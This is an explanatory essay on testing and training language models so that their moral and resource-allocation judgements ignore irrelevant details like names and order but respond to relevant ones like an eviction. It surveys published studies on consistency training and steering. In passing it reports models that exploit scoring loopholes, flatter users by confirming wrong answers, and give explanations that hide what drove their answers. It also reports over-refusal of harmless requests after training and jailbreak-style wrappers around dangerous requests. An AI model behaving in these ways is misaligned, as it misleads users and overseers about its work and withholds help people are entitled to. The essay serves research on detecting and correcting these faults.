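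Lazar reports in *Are Frontier Models Good at Ethics?* that the best models kept 70% to 80% of the sequences in order. When they compared two versions from the same ladder with each other, they chose the expected one about 97% of the time. So they could usually tell which reason was stronger, but they followed that order less reliably when they compared each version with something else. Some of the failures are probably due to chance, since a rate based on 20 choices has a standard error of up to 11 percentage points.

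For the fund, a ladder could raise Ana's arrears from $100 to $900 in steps of $100, and her award should never fall as her arrears rise. The ladder should stop before her arrears exceed the fund, because a smaller award may be right once the fund can't cover them.

### Contextual MoralChoice

*On the Context Sensitivity of LLM Moral Judgment* (Sauter and Schirmer, 2026) reports a large test of sensitivity using a set of cases called Contextual MoralChoice. The dilemmas are mostly about acts such as killing, deceiving and breaking the law, not about distribution, but the method would work for dividing a fund.

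There are 302 base dilemmas, each with one action that breaks a moral rule and one that doesn't. In one, a gang has kidnapped some hostages, and the only way to save them is to kill its leader. Sauter and Schirmer changed the dilemmas in up to three ways. They mentioned further good consequences (killing the leader could also prevent other crimes), added emotion (the hostages are screaming on a recording) or made the relationship closer (the hostages are your family). For each change they calculated

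shift = P(break the rule | changed case) − P(break the rule | base case)

The study tested 22 models, including GPT-5.1 and Claude Sonnet 4.5, with 60 answers per case, ten for each combination of three question forms and two option orders. Nearly all the models became more willing to break the rule, mostly by 5 to 15 percentage points. Mentioning consequences had the largest effect on average. Models that broke rules less often in the base cases shifted about as much as the others.

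The researchers also surveyed 132 people on 20 of the dilemmas, showing each person only one version of each. People shifted by 12.2 points for relationships, 10.5 for emotion and 8.3 for consequences. Consequences, which shifted people the least, shifted most models the most. The table compares six models with the people surveyed. Base agreement is the share of the 20 dilemmas in which the model and the people both favoured breaking the rule, both favoured keeping it or were both divided. The other columns are rank correlations, which are high if the dilemmas that shifted people most also shifted the model most.

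| Model | Base agreement | Consequences | Emotion | Relationship |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| GPT-4o mini | 0.65 | 0.40 | 0.50 | 0.28 |
| DeepSeek-V3 | 0.60 | 0.34 | 0.41 | 0.32 |
| Claude Sonnet 4.5 | 0.50 | 0.40 | 0.20 | 0.09 |
| Llama 3.1 70B | 0.45 | 0.17 | −0.12 | 0.43 |
| Qwen3 8B | 0.45 | 0.24 | 0.37 | 0.39 |
| OpenHermes 2.5 Mistral 7B | 0.35 | 0.52 | 0.61 | 0.18 |

Of the models tested, OpenHermes matched people's judgements least in the base cases, but it matched their shifts best for two of the three changes. Sauter and Schirmer conclude that agreement on base cases doesn't imply agreement on how context should change a judgement. So a developer who has checked only that a model divides resources as people do in ordinary cases can't assume it will respond to an eviction as people would.

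The survey is too small to show that the two are unrelated. With 20 dilemmas, a rank correlation needs to be about 0.45 to be distinguishable from chance, and only three of the eighteen in the table are that high. Only about 33 people saw each version of a dilemma, so the human shift on any one dilemma has a standard error of around 12 points, as large as the average shift. This noise would weaken the correlations even for a model that matched people perfectly.

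A large shift isn't necessarily a good one, either. Preventing more deaths is a reason to choose differently. Whether a family tie should count depends on the role of the person choosing. Screams mostly make vivid a fear that anyone could have inferred, so a large shift in response to them may be an error. Sauter and Schirmer acknowledge that they didn't test irrelevant changes for comparison, so some of the shift may have come just from adding text, as it did when Shaw and colleagues put neutral stories in front of easy dilemmas. Length can't explain the effect of the relationship versions, which are only one or two words longer than the originals, but it might explain some of the effect of the consequence versions, which are about ten words longer.

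For an indivisible good, such as a flat or a kidney, a tester may prefer to count how often a change in context reverses the model's choice. A model that was nearly undecided will reverse after a slight nudge, so Sauter and Schirmer also report how often each model's base answers were within ten points of an even split. DeepSeek-V3 and GPT-4.1 were seldom that close to even but still reversed often when the context changed, which is better evidence that the new facts affected their choices.

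### Finding the relevant facts unaided

Short test cases make the important facts easy to see, but a real applicant may mention an eviction halfway through a page about a stolen bicycle. In *Beyond Verdicts*, Snoswell, Kilov and Lazar argue that existing evaluations focus too much on whether models match human judgements.

In a related 2026 article in *Nature*, Julia Haas and colleagues from Google DeepMind and several universities distinguish moral performance, giving acceptable answers, from moral competence, giving them because of the morally relevant considerations. To test for competence, they want each question to have many details that a tester can swap, some relevant and some not, according to UAB Reporter (2026), a publication of one co-author's university. For example, deceiving your spouse is usually wrong but may be fine if you are planning a surprise party, while the day of the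 week makes no difference. They also want new questions, because models have already read the old ones and the commentary on them.

*Discerning What Matters* (Kilov, Hendy and colleagues, 2026) tested whether models can pick out the relevant facts. Six models and some members of the public listed the morally relevant features of a case, weighed them, explained them, reached a judgement and identified what further information would help. Other people then compared the answers in pairs.

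In the first experiment, on 12 cases from published research, no model did worse than the human answers on any of the five tasks. GPT-4o was the best at identifying relevant features, and judges would prefer its answer to the human one an estimated 58% of the time. The second experiment used 12 new cases with the relevant facts placed among irrelevant ones. Three models did worse than the public at identifying features. Claude 3.7 Sonnet came last, with an estimated preference rate of about 41%. GPT-4o, o1 and Llama 3.3 did about as well as the public, and so did professional philosophers.

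The irrelevant details may not have caused the reversal, because the two experiments also differed in other ways. The new cases were absent from the models' training data, and they weren't just the old cases with irrelevant details added. The researchers also chose the best of several human answers to each case, so the human standard was higher than a typical person's.

A later study by members of the same group, *A Scalable Approach to Evaluating Moral Sensitivity in LLMs* (2026), used paired tests instead. Models listed the relevant features of 1,000 cases, each with and without distracting material, and identified substantially the same features both times. According to Lazar, the distractions included surrounding chat transcripts, and they did confuse a very small model with half a billion parameters. The paired design and far larger set of cases make this better evidence than the earlier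 reversal, so noise is probably much less of a problem for current models than the first study suggested.

But comparing a model's two lists tests only invariance, so a model passes even if it misses the eviction in both the clean and noisy versions. Lazar acknowledges that the test may be too easy to tell good models apart. The charity's tester could also check whether the model responds to relevant facts by adding an eviction to some of the long applications and seeing whether Ana's award rises as much as it does when her first sentence mentions the landlord.

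### Stated principles and actual choices

A model may also recognise that a fact matters and then not act on it. Gu, Wang and Han (2025), in *Alignment Revisited*, compared the principles that models endorse with the choices they make. They wrote 23 general questions, such as whether it is acceptable to sacrifice one life to save five, and put each to the models in ten paraphrases. They then gave the models specific choices that involved the same principle. If A is the principle a model favours in general, its deviation is

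D = |P(chooses by A in the specific cases) − P(endorses A in general)|

The average deviation was 0.371 for GPT-4.1 and 0.355 for Gemini 2.0 Flash. On the five questions about equality and fairness, it was lower, at 0.203 and 0.248 respectively.

Some of that deviation may be good judgement. In one case, a self-driving car can save five pedestrians by hitting one other person, and in the next it would have to hit two. A model that accepts the first trade and rejects the second has responded to a relevant fact, but its deviation rises. Deviation would also rise for a model that says need should come first and then gives the recruiting prize to Ben. The measure can't distinguish inconsistency from sensitivity unless someone first labels which differences between the cases are relevant.

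Measuring invariance error is more useful when the changed detail is irrelevant under the model's own stated principle. If that principle is that a tenant's name should never matter, but the model's invariance error for names is 80 dollars, its choices conflict with its principle, whichever theory of justice is right. The tester should ask for the principle in a separate conversation, because Gu and colleagues warn that a model's answers are often shaped to be consistent with what it has just written.

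### Who should label the changes

Both scores depend on the labels, and no one group is well placed to write all of them. The trustees can say what the fund is for, and a lawyer can say which traits they may not use. Tenants know things the others may not have thought of, such as which late bills a landlord will tolerate. A survey of the public can suggest labels but shouldn't decide them.

Moral experts make mistakes too. In a benchmark called MoReBench, professional philosophers listed items that a good analysis of a dilemma should cover, and models' open-ended analyses earned roughly 60% to 75% of the marks. In *Are LLMs Bad at Moral Reasoning?*, Zhu and Lazar (2026) asked models to write the lists themselves. Lists by Gemini 2.5 Pro, GPT-5.4 and Claude Opus 4.6 captured 84% to 89% of the philosophers' content. In a wider comparison, items found only in the models' lists outnumbered items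 found only in the philosophers' lists by more than two to one. Zhu and Lazar also found that 44% of the philosophers' items broke the benchmark's rule about generality, and rewriting those items raised the models' scores by 18.4 points on average.

So some of what looked like poor moral reasoning was poor labelling, and a charity could sensibly ask a model which features its trustees have overlooked. But Llama 3.2 3B, a small, old model, also captured 81% of the philosophers' content. Listing considerations seems easy, and a long list doesn't settle which of them should change the division, or by how much. People should decide that before anyone sees the model's answers, preferably with several of them working separately, and any label they disagree about counts as contested.

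### Contested labels

Lazar judges moral competence by whether answers are well reasoned and within a socially acceptable range, not by whether they match a single right answer. In a test of distributive choices, that means leaving contested pairs out of both main scores and reporting them separately, so that nobody mistakes a disagreement about fault for an error.

Contested pairs can still reveal errors if the tester adds a rule that settles the dispute. The award should change under a rule such as "debts that tenants brought on themselves count for half", and stay the same under a rule that the cause of a debt makes no difference. A model that penalises Ana equally under both rules isn't following the charity's policy.

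The tester can also check whether the model applies its own view evenly. Suppose Ana's award falls by 200 dollars when she lent her rent money to her brother, but Ben's falls by only 50 dollars when the facts are reversed and he lent his rent money to his brother. Nobody could defend counting the same loan four times as heavily against Ana, so the 150-dollar difference is an error on every view.

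### Disguising the test

Two applications that are identical except for the names look like a test, which may be why Lukk's models mostly split the money equally in open comparisons. Putting the two halves of a minimal pair in separate conversations helps, but a choice between Ana and Ben will still look like a test if everything else about them matches.

In a disguised version, the tester varies several features at once and assigns them at random. One prompt might have Ana first, a stolen bicycle, $400 in arrears and a plain template, and another might have Ben first, a sick child and a different debt. The effect of order is Ana's average share when she comes first minus her average share when she doesn't. Random assignment balances the other features across the two groups, apart from chance differences.

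Disguising the test requires more runs because the stories make the awards vary more. If the standard deviation rises from 120 dollars to 300, the tester needs (300 / 120)² = 6.25 times as many answers for the same precision. The tester recovers some of the lost efficiency because every answer provides evidence about order, template, names and arrears at once.

Relevant changes also need to be disguised. A model might respond to an eviction when it is the only difference between two tidy applications, but miss it among the other details in a real tenant's application. If the open and disguised versions give different results, the disguised ones better predict how the model will distribute the fund.

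The tester should keep some cases unpublished so that they don't end up in a later model's training data. To check how well the test prompts are disguised, the tester can ask the model in a separate conversation what each prompt seems to be for, as Vohra and Ravikiran did.

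## Training the right invariances

When tests show that a model gives Ana less because her application comes second, its developer can try to correct the error through training. Researchers have several methods for this, but they have mostly tried them on multiple-choice questions and product reviews, not on decisions about dividing money. The difficulty is teaching the model to ignore the order of the applications without also teaching it to ignore the eviction.

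### Training on swapped details

The simplest method changes only the training data. The developer takes past cases whose divisions the charity still endorses, copies each one with an irrelevant detail changed, and trains the model on both versions. The copy might swap the tenants' names or list the tenants in reverse order, but each award stays with the same facts. If past caseworkers gave tenants with Asian names $50 less for the same debts, swapping the names makes every award appear equally often with both kinds of name, so the name no longer helps predict the award.

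The same approach works for wording. According to *Prompt-agnostic Language Models* (2026), people can't write enough templates by hand, so later studies have had a model write the variations.

A swap covers only the details that someone thought to change, and some are hard to change without changing others. Rewriting Ana's letter in weaker English, for example, might also blur what she says about her rent. *Counterfactual Invariance to Spurious Correlations* (Veitch, D'Amour and colleagues, 2021) adds that models may not generalise well from edited examples.

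### Consistency training

Consistency training also uses two versions of a prompt, but the target answer comes from the model itself. *Bias-Augmented Consistency Training Reduces Biased Reasoning in Chain-of-Thought* (Chua, Rees et al., 2024) introduced the form of it that later work builds on.

1. Ask the model a question with no irrelevant cue in it, and save its reasoning and answer.
2. Add a cue, such as a user's remark that the answer might be B.
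3. Train the model to give the saved reply to the question with the cue.

This training doesn't require anyone to know the right answer. In the hardship fund example, the saved reply might give Ana 900 dollars, and the cue might be the caseworker's remark about the smell in the office.

Chua and colleagues trained GPT-3.5 on 10,000 examples, using only the cue in which a user suggests an answer. They tested it on new questions with that cue and eight others. They also gave a control model similar extra training on its own answers, but without cues. The first three rows of the table show, in percentage points, how much more often a cue led each model to a particular wrong answer. The last two show how often the model changed its answer.

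| Cue or change | Before training | Control | Consistency training |
|---|---|---|---|
| The user suggests an answer (used in training) | 23 | 16 | 3 |
| An irrelevant fact about one option | 14 | 12 | 6 |
| An argument for a wrong answer | 67 | 72 | 59 |
| The user asks "Are you sure?" | 50 | 39 | 17 |
| Two texts to compare appear in the other order | 51 | 48 | 49 |

Across the eight cues that the training left out, the average fell from 43 to 27, compared with 38 for the control. But training didn't reduce the effect of order any more than the control did, and it didn't make the model's answers more stable when the question was paraphrased. A charity's forms are likely to vary in both order and wording. Chua and colleagues suggest that order is harder because the prompt contains no extra text to ignore. Two applications also have to come in some order, so there is no neutral version to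 start from.

### Matching rates and activations

Imran, Gupta and colleagues (2026), in *Consistency Training while Mitigating Obfuscation via Rate Matching*, designed a method that doesn't need a neutral version of the prompt. It samples many answers to each version and measures how often a chosen outcome occurs. Reinforcement learning then rewards answers that bring the rates closer together.

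Suppose Ana and Ben have equal claims to one flat, and a model recommends Ana in 70% of its answers when she comes first and 30% when she comes second. The target could be the mean, 50%. Let p be the current rate for one order, and let T be 1 if an answer recommends Ana and 0 if it doesn't. The reward for that answer is

reward = −(p − target) × (T − p)

When Ana comes first, recommending her earns −0.2 × 0.3 = −0.06, and recommending Ben earns −0.2 × (−0.7) = 0.14. The model therefore learns to recommend Ana less often in that order. The signs reverse when she comes second.

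Imran and colleagues always used a neutral prompt as the target, so they haven't shown that rate matching removes order effects. They trained Llama 3.1 8B and GPT-OSS-20B on multiple-choice questions with one kind of cue. On other kinds of cue, rate matching reduced cue-following about as much as Chua's method in Llama and more in GPT-OSS. It needed 64 questions, compared with about 2,000 for Chua's method, but had to sample 256 answers for each.

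Irpan, Turner and colleagues (2025), in *Consistency Training Helps Stop Sycophancy and Jailbreaks*, compared training on outputs, as Chua did, with training on internal activations. The second method makes the model process a prompt with a cue much as it originally processed the prompt without one. Its penalty is

average of ‖h(x′) − h₀(x)‖²

where h(x′) is the model's activation on the prompt with the cue and h₀(x) is the original model's activation on the prompt without it. The average covers every layer of the model and the stretch of text at the end that both prompts share.

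Output training and activation training worked about equally well against sycophancy. When a user suggested a wrong answer, Gemma 3 27B avoided it 68% of the time before training and about 80% after either method. Gemini 2.5 Flash started at 86% and reached 89% with output training and 87% with activation training.

Their other task was resisting dangerous requests wrapped in distracting text. After output training, Gemini 2.5 Flash was far better at refusing these requests, but it also refused more harmless requests that resembled them. On one set of 105 harmless prompts, the share it answered fell from 98% to 73%. Irpan and colleagues attribute part of the fall to how they selected the training settings, and they expect that adding examples of harmless requests would help.

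### Consistently wrong

All these methods assume that the model's usual answer is worth copying. In *Consistency Training Can Entrench Misalignment*, Africa and Mani (2026) tested what happens when it isn't. They deliberately gave open models a fault and then applied one of seven kinds of consistency training.

In models that exploited loopholes in how a task was scored, output training reduced the behaviour by an average of 48.5 percentage points, and activation training by 55.2. But in models trained to confirm users' arithmetic, activation training raised the rate of confirming wrong answers by 18.8 points. Output training raised it by 10, but the results varied too much to be sure of that increase. Africa and Mani think that consistency training tends to strengthen faults that persist across different versions of a prompt and weaken those that appear only in some.

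If a model has the fault of splitting every fund equally, it may give Ana 600 dollars despite the eviction. Training on that saved reply then teaches the model to give her 600 whatever the caseworker says about the office. The developer should therefore check the original answers first. Irpan and colleagues did this for dangerous requests by keeping only prompts that the model had handled safely without the distracting text.

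### When the model ignores too much

Even when the original answers are good, a model may learn to ignore more than it should. In *Consistency Training Suppresses Cue Following Without Teaching Cue Selectivity*, Gupta, Zhang and Jin (2026) tested whether models that had learned to resist a user's wrong suggestions would still follow correct ones. They used four methods, including the three above, on Gemma 2 2B and Llama 3.1 8B.

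The models mostly did not distinguish correct suggestions from wrong ones. When the suggestion came before the answer options, correct and wrong suggestions lost about the same amount of influence on the same questions. Pooled over all positions in the prompt, correct suggestions lost 1.1 to 1.4 times as much influence as wrong ones for every method except output training on Llama, which barely reduced the influence of wrong ones. Gupta and colleagues point out that ignoring the cue completely minimises all of these objectives, so nothing in the training preserves the influence of correct suggestions.

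This is a hard version of the problem because right and wrong suggestions look identical, and the model has to know the answer to tell them apart. An eviction looks nothing like a change of order, so it should be easier for a model to respond to the eviction and ignore the order. For the fund, the closer equivalent is telling a true claim of eviction from a false one. A model trained to resist invented hardship might well learn to discount real hardship too.

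### A penalty for failing to move

One possible remedy is to add a penalty for ignoring relevant facts. The objective below illustrates this by combining published parts, but it is not an established method.

total loss = L + λI + μR

- L is the task loss, here the average gap between the model's awards and awards that the trustees have approved.
- I is the average of |y(x′) − y(x)| over irrelevant pairs.
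- R is the average of max(0, m − s × (y(x′) − y(x))) over relevant pairs.

Ana's award, y, is in dollars instead of shares to keep the numbers readable. The sign s is +1 if the change favours Ana and −1 if it favours Ben, and m is the smallest acceptable shift in her award. R is zero once the award has moved at least m dollars in the right direction. The weights λ and μ on the two penalties are both 1 here.

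Suppose the trustees have approved awards in 20 cases. In 19 of them, neither tenant has an urgent need and Ana gets 600 dollars. In the other, she faces eviction and gets 900 dollars. There is one irrelevant pair, which reverses the order, and one relevant pair, which adds the eviction with m = 300.

| Invented model | Ana first | Ben first | Ana first, facing eviction | L | I | R | L + I | L + I + R |
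|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Always equal | 600 | 600 | 600 | 15 | 0 | 300 | 15 | 315 |
| Slightly swayed by order | 620 | 580 | 900 | 19 | 40 | 20 | 59 | 79 |
| Gives Ana everything | 600 | 600 | 1,200 | 15 | 0 | 0 | 15 | 15 |
| Well-behaved | 600 | 600 | 900 | 0 | 0 | 0 | 0 | 0 |

Without the third term, the only penalty is I. This penalty is never negative and is always zero for the equal splitter, so equal splitting minimises it whatever pairs the developer adds. The well-behaved model also has a penalty of zero, but a real model in training is more likely to resemble the one in the second row. Without R, that model could lower its loss from 59 to 15 by no longer responding to evictions. With R, the same change would raise its loss from 79 to 315.

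The task loss could partly serve this purpose. If half the approved cases were evictions, the equal splitter's loss would be 150 dollars instead of 15. The third term is most useful when approved awards are scarce, because trustees can often agree on whether an award should rise or fall before they agree on the amount.

The third row shows a weakness in R, which doesn't penalize giving Ana the whole fund because the margin m sets only a minimum size for the move. A developer who can justify a range of moves should add a similar penalty for moves above it. The developer also needs pairs in which the eviction should change nothing, because the money is a prize that Ben won.

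It is uncertain how well a third term would work. Gupta and colleagues tried two versions of output training whose targets took account of whether a suggestion was right. Neither taught the models to tell good suggestions from bad ones, and both mostly weakened the training. They also cite a 2026 experiment by Qian Wang and colleagues that seems more promising. It used reinforcement learning on cues that were right half the time and rewarded correct answers whether the cue was right or wrong. The models still did well when the cue was right.

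In their kidney study, Dickerson and colleagues trained models directly on distributive choices, but they used people's decisions as the target and did not add these penalties.

### When nobody can write the other version

Some irrelevant features run through a whole letter, so nobody can produce a clean pair. Veitch and colleagues study how to train a model in that situation from ordinary records. Their goal, counterfactual invariance, is that

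f(X(z)) = f(X(z′))

Here f is the model's prediction and X(z) is the letter as it would have been with the irrelevant feature set to z. For a protected trait, this is equivalent to Kusner and colleagues' counterfactual fairness. The counterfactual letter doesn't exist, so the developer has to penalise something measurable in the records instead. There are two main candidates, and the right one depends on what caused what.

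Suppose the model reads applicants' letters to predict who is behind on the rent, and should ignore their district. In Ana's district 40 of 100 applicants are behind, and in Ben's 10 of 100 are. Because the arrears came first and shaped the letters, the right penalty applies when predictions differ by district among tenants who are equally behind. A perfect predictor would incur no penalty. The other penalty requires the same overall rate of predicted arrears in both districts, which would force at least 30 mistakes across the 200 letters.

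Now suppose the model learns from old awards, and the feature it should ignore is the form's layout. The letters came first and influenced the awards. One branch had more money and its own form, so that form goes with larger awards even though the two branches' tenants were equally needy. The model's predictions should have the same distribution for both forms. Comparing tenants who received the same award would be a mistake, because a tenant who got 700 dollars from the poorer branch was probably needier than one who got 700 from the richer branch.

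The second argument fails if the richer branch also had needier tenants, because the penalty would remove some real differences in need. Veitch and colleagues acknowledge that their method can be too conservative when the irrelevant feature and the relevant facts have a common cause.

The researchers tested the penalties on BERT, a small language model from 2018. In one experiment, they attached a meaningless marker to common words in Amazon reviews and trained BERT to predict the score. With the right penalty, changing the marker altered 1.4% of predictions. With the wrong one, it altered at least 2.8%, and accuracy fell. In another experiment on reviews, the wrong penalty made the model more sensitive to the feature it was supposed to ignore. On a third task, too strong a penalty made the model give the same answer to every input, like an AI that always splits the fund equally.

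### Models that learn the pairs

Lukk's models split the money equally when only the names differed, but much less often when the stories differed too. If a developer trains on pairs that differ only in the names, the model may learn to be even-handed when two applications otherwise match and continue to favour some names when they don't.

Experiments with cues suggest that this worry is realistic. When Gupta and colleagues placed every training cue before the question, activation training removed most of the influence of wrong suggestions in that position, but less than a tenth of it when the suggestions came at the end of the prompt. Putting the training cues in four different places made output training effective at the end as well, although on Llama it halved the improvement at the front. Variety in wording also helps. When Chua and colleagues trained with one wording of their cue instead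 of 64 paraphrases, the reduction on new kinds of cue fell from 37% to 20%.

For the fund, a developer can disguise the training pairs the same way as the test pairs and hold out some kinds of irrelevant change for testing. The developer needs to repeat the tests after any later training. When Gupta and colleagues gave their models a little more training on ordinary instructions, cue-following rose again. It also rose in models that had never had consistency training.

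The model's own explanations are a poor check on whether the training worked. Imran and colleagues found that, in cases where a cue had changed the answer, explanations mentioned the cue less often after output training, even though it still influenced the models. This happened because the saved replies the models were trained to copy never mentioned a cue. A caseworker might therefore read a neutral explanation for an award that depended on Ana's name. Rate matching mostly avoided this problem because it rewards only the outcome, not the explanation.

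### Whose view of fault?

Someone has to decide which pairs are relevant and what sign each one gets. If they decide that Ana should receive less because she lent her rent money to her brother, R will train the model to penalise her, and every charity that uses the model will apply that judgement. Labelling the loan irrelevant builds in Anderson's view instead.

Consistency training needs no labels, but its targets are the model's own answers, which contain its opinions. Lukk's models already gave less to people who had caused their own hardship. Training them to repeat their usual answers would make them do so more consistently, even though no one had decided they should.

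A developer can leave disputed pairs out of both penalties, or add the charity's policy to the prompt. If the policy gives half weight to debts that tenants brought on themselves, the loan belongs in R with a negative sign, but if it ignores the cause, the loan belongs in I. Training on both versions teaches the model to follow the policy without favouring either view of fault.

Similar choices arise when the asker's background varies. *Position* (2026) proposes training models to answer people of different backgrounds alike when background is irrelevant to the task, while still using legitimate context. *Information-Consistent Language Model Recommendations through Group Relative Policy Optimization* (2025) uses reinforcement learning for a similar goal, giving users the same information regardless of characteristics such as gender. Both approaches require someone to decide when a person's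 background is relevant, as it is for a grant reserved for disabled tenants.

### Steering from inside the model

Activation steering changes a model's behaviour without retraining it. Sauter and Schirmer used it on Llama 3.1 8B to control how strongly extra context changed its answers to their moral dilemmas. For each dilemma they subtracted the model's activation without the extra context from its activation with it. They averaged these differences into one direction s, giving more weight to dilemmas where the context had made the model more willing to break a rule. While the model answered new dilemmas, they replaced its activation h at one layer with

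h′ = h + αs

and rescaled the result to its original length. They varied α from −5 to 5. Positive values made the model respond more strongly to consequences, emotion and relationships. Negative values reduced the response to zero and then reversed it, so that the context made the model less willing to break the rule than it had been before. Steering cost 1 to 3 percentage points on tests of general ability.

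They also tried asking for more or less sensitivity in the system prompt. Steering increased sensitivity to all three kinds of context more than the prompt did. It reduced sensitivity to emotion and relationships at least as well as the prompt, but the prompt was better at reducing sensitivity to consequences.

The method may push the model towards a particular choice rather than make it more sensitive to context. The direction s points towards breaking the rule, and Sauter and Schirmer note that adding it to a dilemma without extra context can simulate the missing context. An "eviction" direction built the same way might raise Ana's award even if nobody had threatened to evict her.

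In *Understanding the Mechanism of Altruism in Large Language Models* (first released in April 2026), Zhang, Wang and colleagues had the same Llama model play the dictator game with 100 dollars and changed one word in the system prompt. The model gave away 49.1% on average when described as a "generous" decision maker, 22.1% when described as a "selfish" one, and 46.4% with neither word.

To find what had changed inside the model, the researchers used sparse autoencoders, which break a model's activations into many simpler features. They selected the 2,048 features, about 0.024% of the total, that best captured the difference between the two prompts. Most were in the middle layers. They then sorted some of these features by whether they were more active in quick judgements, such as rating a sentence's mood, or in problems that take several steps.

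The 328 features in the second group influenced the split much more. When the researchers kept the word "generous" in the prompt but gave these features their values from the selfish prompt, giving fell by 10.3 percentage points. The same change reduced giving by 1.0 point when made to the 327 features from the quick judgements, and by 0.6 points when made to a random set of the remaining features. So the located features affect the split, though Zhang and colleagues caution that they may be only part of the mechanism.

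The researchers combined both groups into a steering direction and used it with the neutral prompt. Steering moved the model towards an equal split or towards giving nothing, depending on which way it was applied. It also had large side effects in other games. In a game where an investor sends money to a partner who may return some of it, the model sent 16.4% of its money without steering, 43.2% with generous steering and 2.8% with selfish steering. Its answers to three numerical puzzles hardly changed, so the direction wasn't just making every number larger or smaller.

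The direction may, however, be closer to "split it evenly" than to generosity. In the ultimatum game, generous steering also raised the smallest offer that the model would accept, whereas a merely generous player would accept less. Some of the features are also linked to words such as "split", "equal" and "50". An even-split direction would be harmful in a hardship fund, because it could pull Ana's award back towards 600 dollars when she needs 900. Zhang and colleagues didn't test divisions between two other people, so this remains a guess.

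### Putting the criteria in writing

Written principles can express conditions that a single steering direction can't, such as "an eviction counts when the money is for hardship". In constitutional AI, a training method Anthropic researchers introduced in 2022, a model drafts an answer, criticises it against a written principle and rewrites it. The developers train the model on the rewritten answers. Next, a model compares pairs of answers using the principles, and the developers use its choices for further training.

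The quality of the result depends on the principles and on how well the model applies them. Self-criticism alone doesn't guarantee an improvement. Africa and Mani had their faulty models revise their own drafts with no principle to follow, then trained them on the revisions. After this training, the models that already flattered users confirmed wrong answers 7.8 percentage points more often on average.

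A charity that uses someone else's model usually can't retrain it or access its activations, but it can put its allocation criteria in the prompt. For example, it could write: "First pay any bill a tenant must pay to keep their home, if the fund can cover it. Split the rest equally. Ignore the cause of the debt." The trustees can read this, argue about it and change it when the next fund has a different purpose. Cookson and colleagues got better results from some models by stating such criteria mathematically.

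Experiments by Shaw's group and by Christian and Mazor showed that prompts are less reliable for telling a model what to ignore. So it makes sense for developers to train the invariances that almost every fund needs, such as ignoring names, and for each charity to state its own criteria. The charity's software can check for order effects by submitting the applications in both orders. It should show the caseworker both answers instead of averaging them, because the average of 900 and 700 dollars would leave Ana 100 dollars short of her rent.
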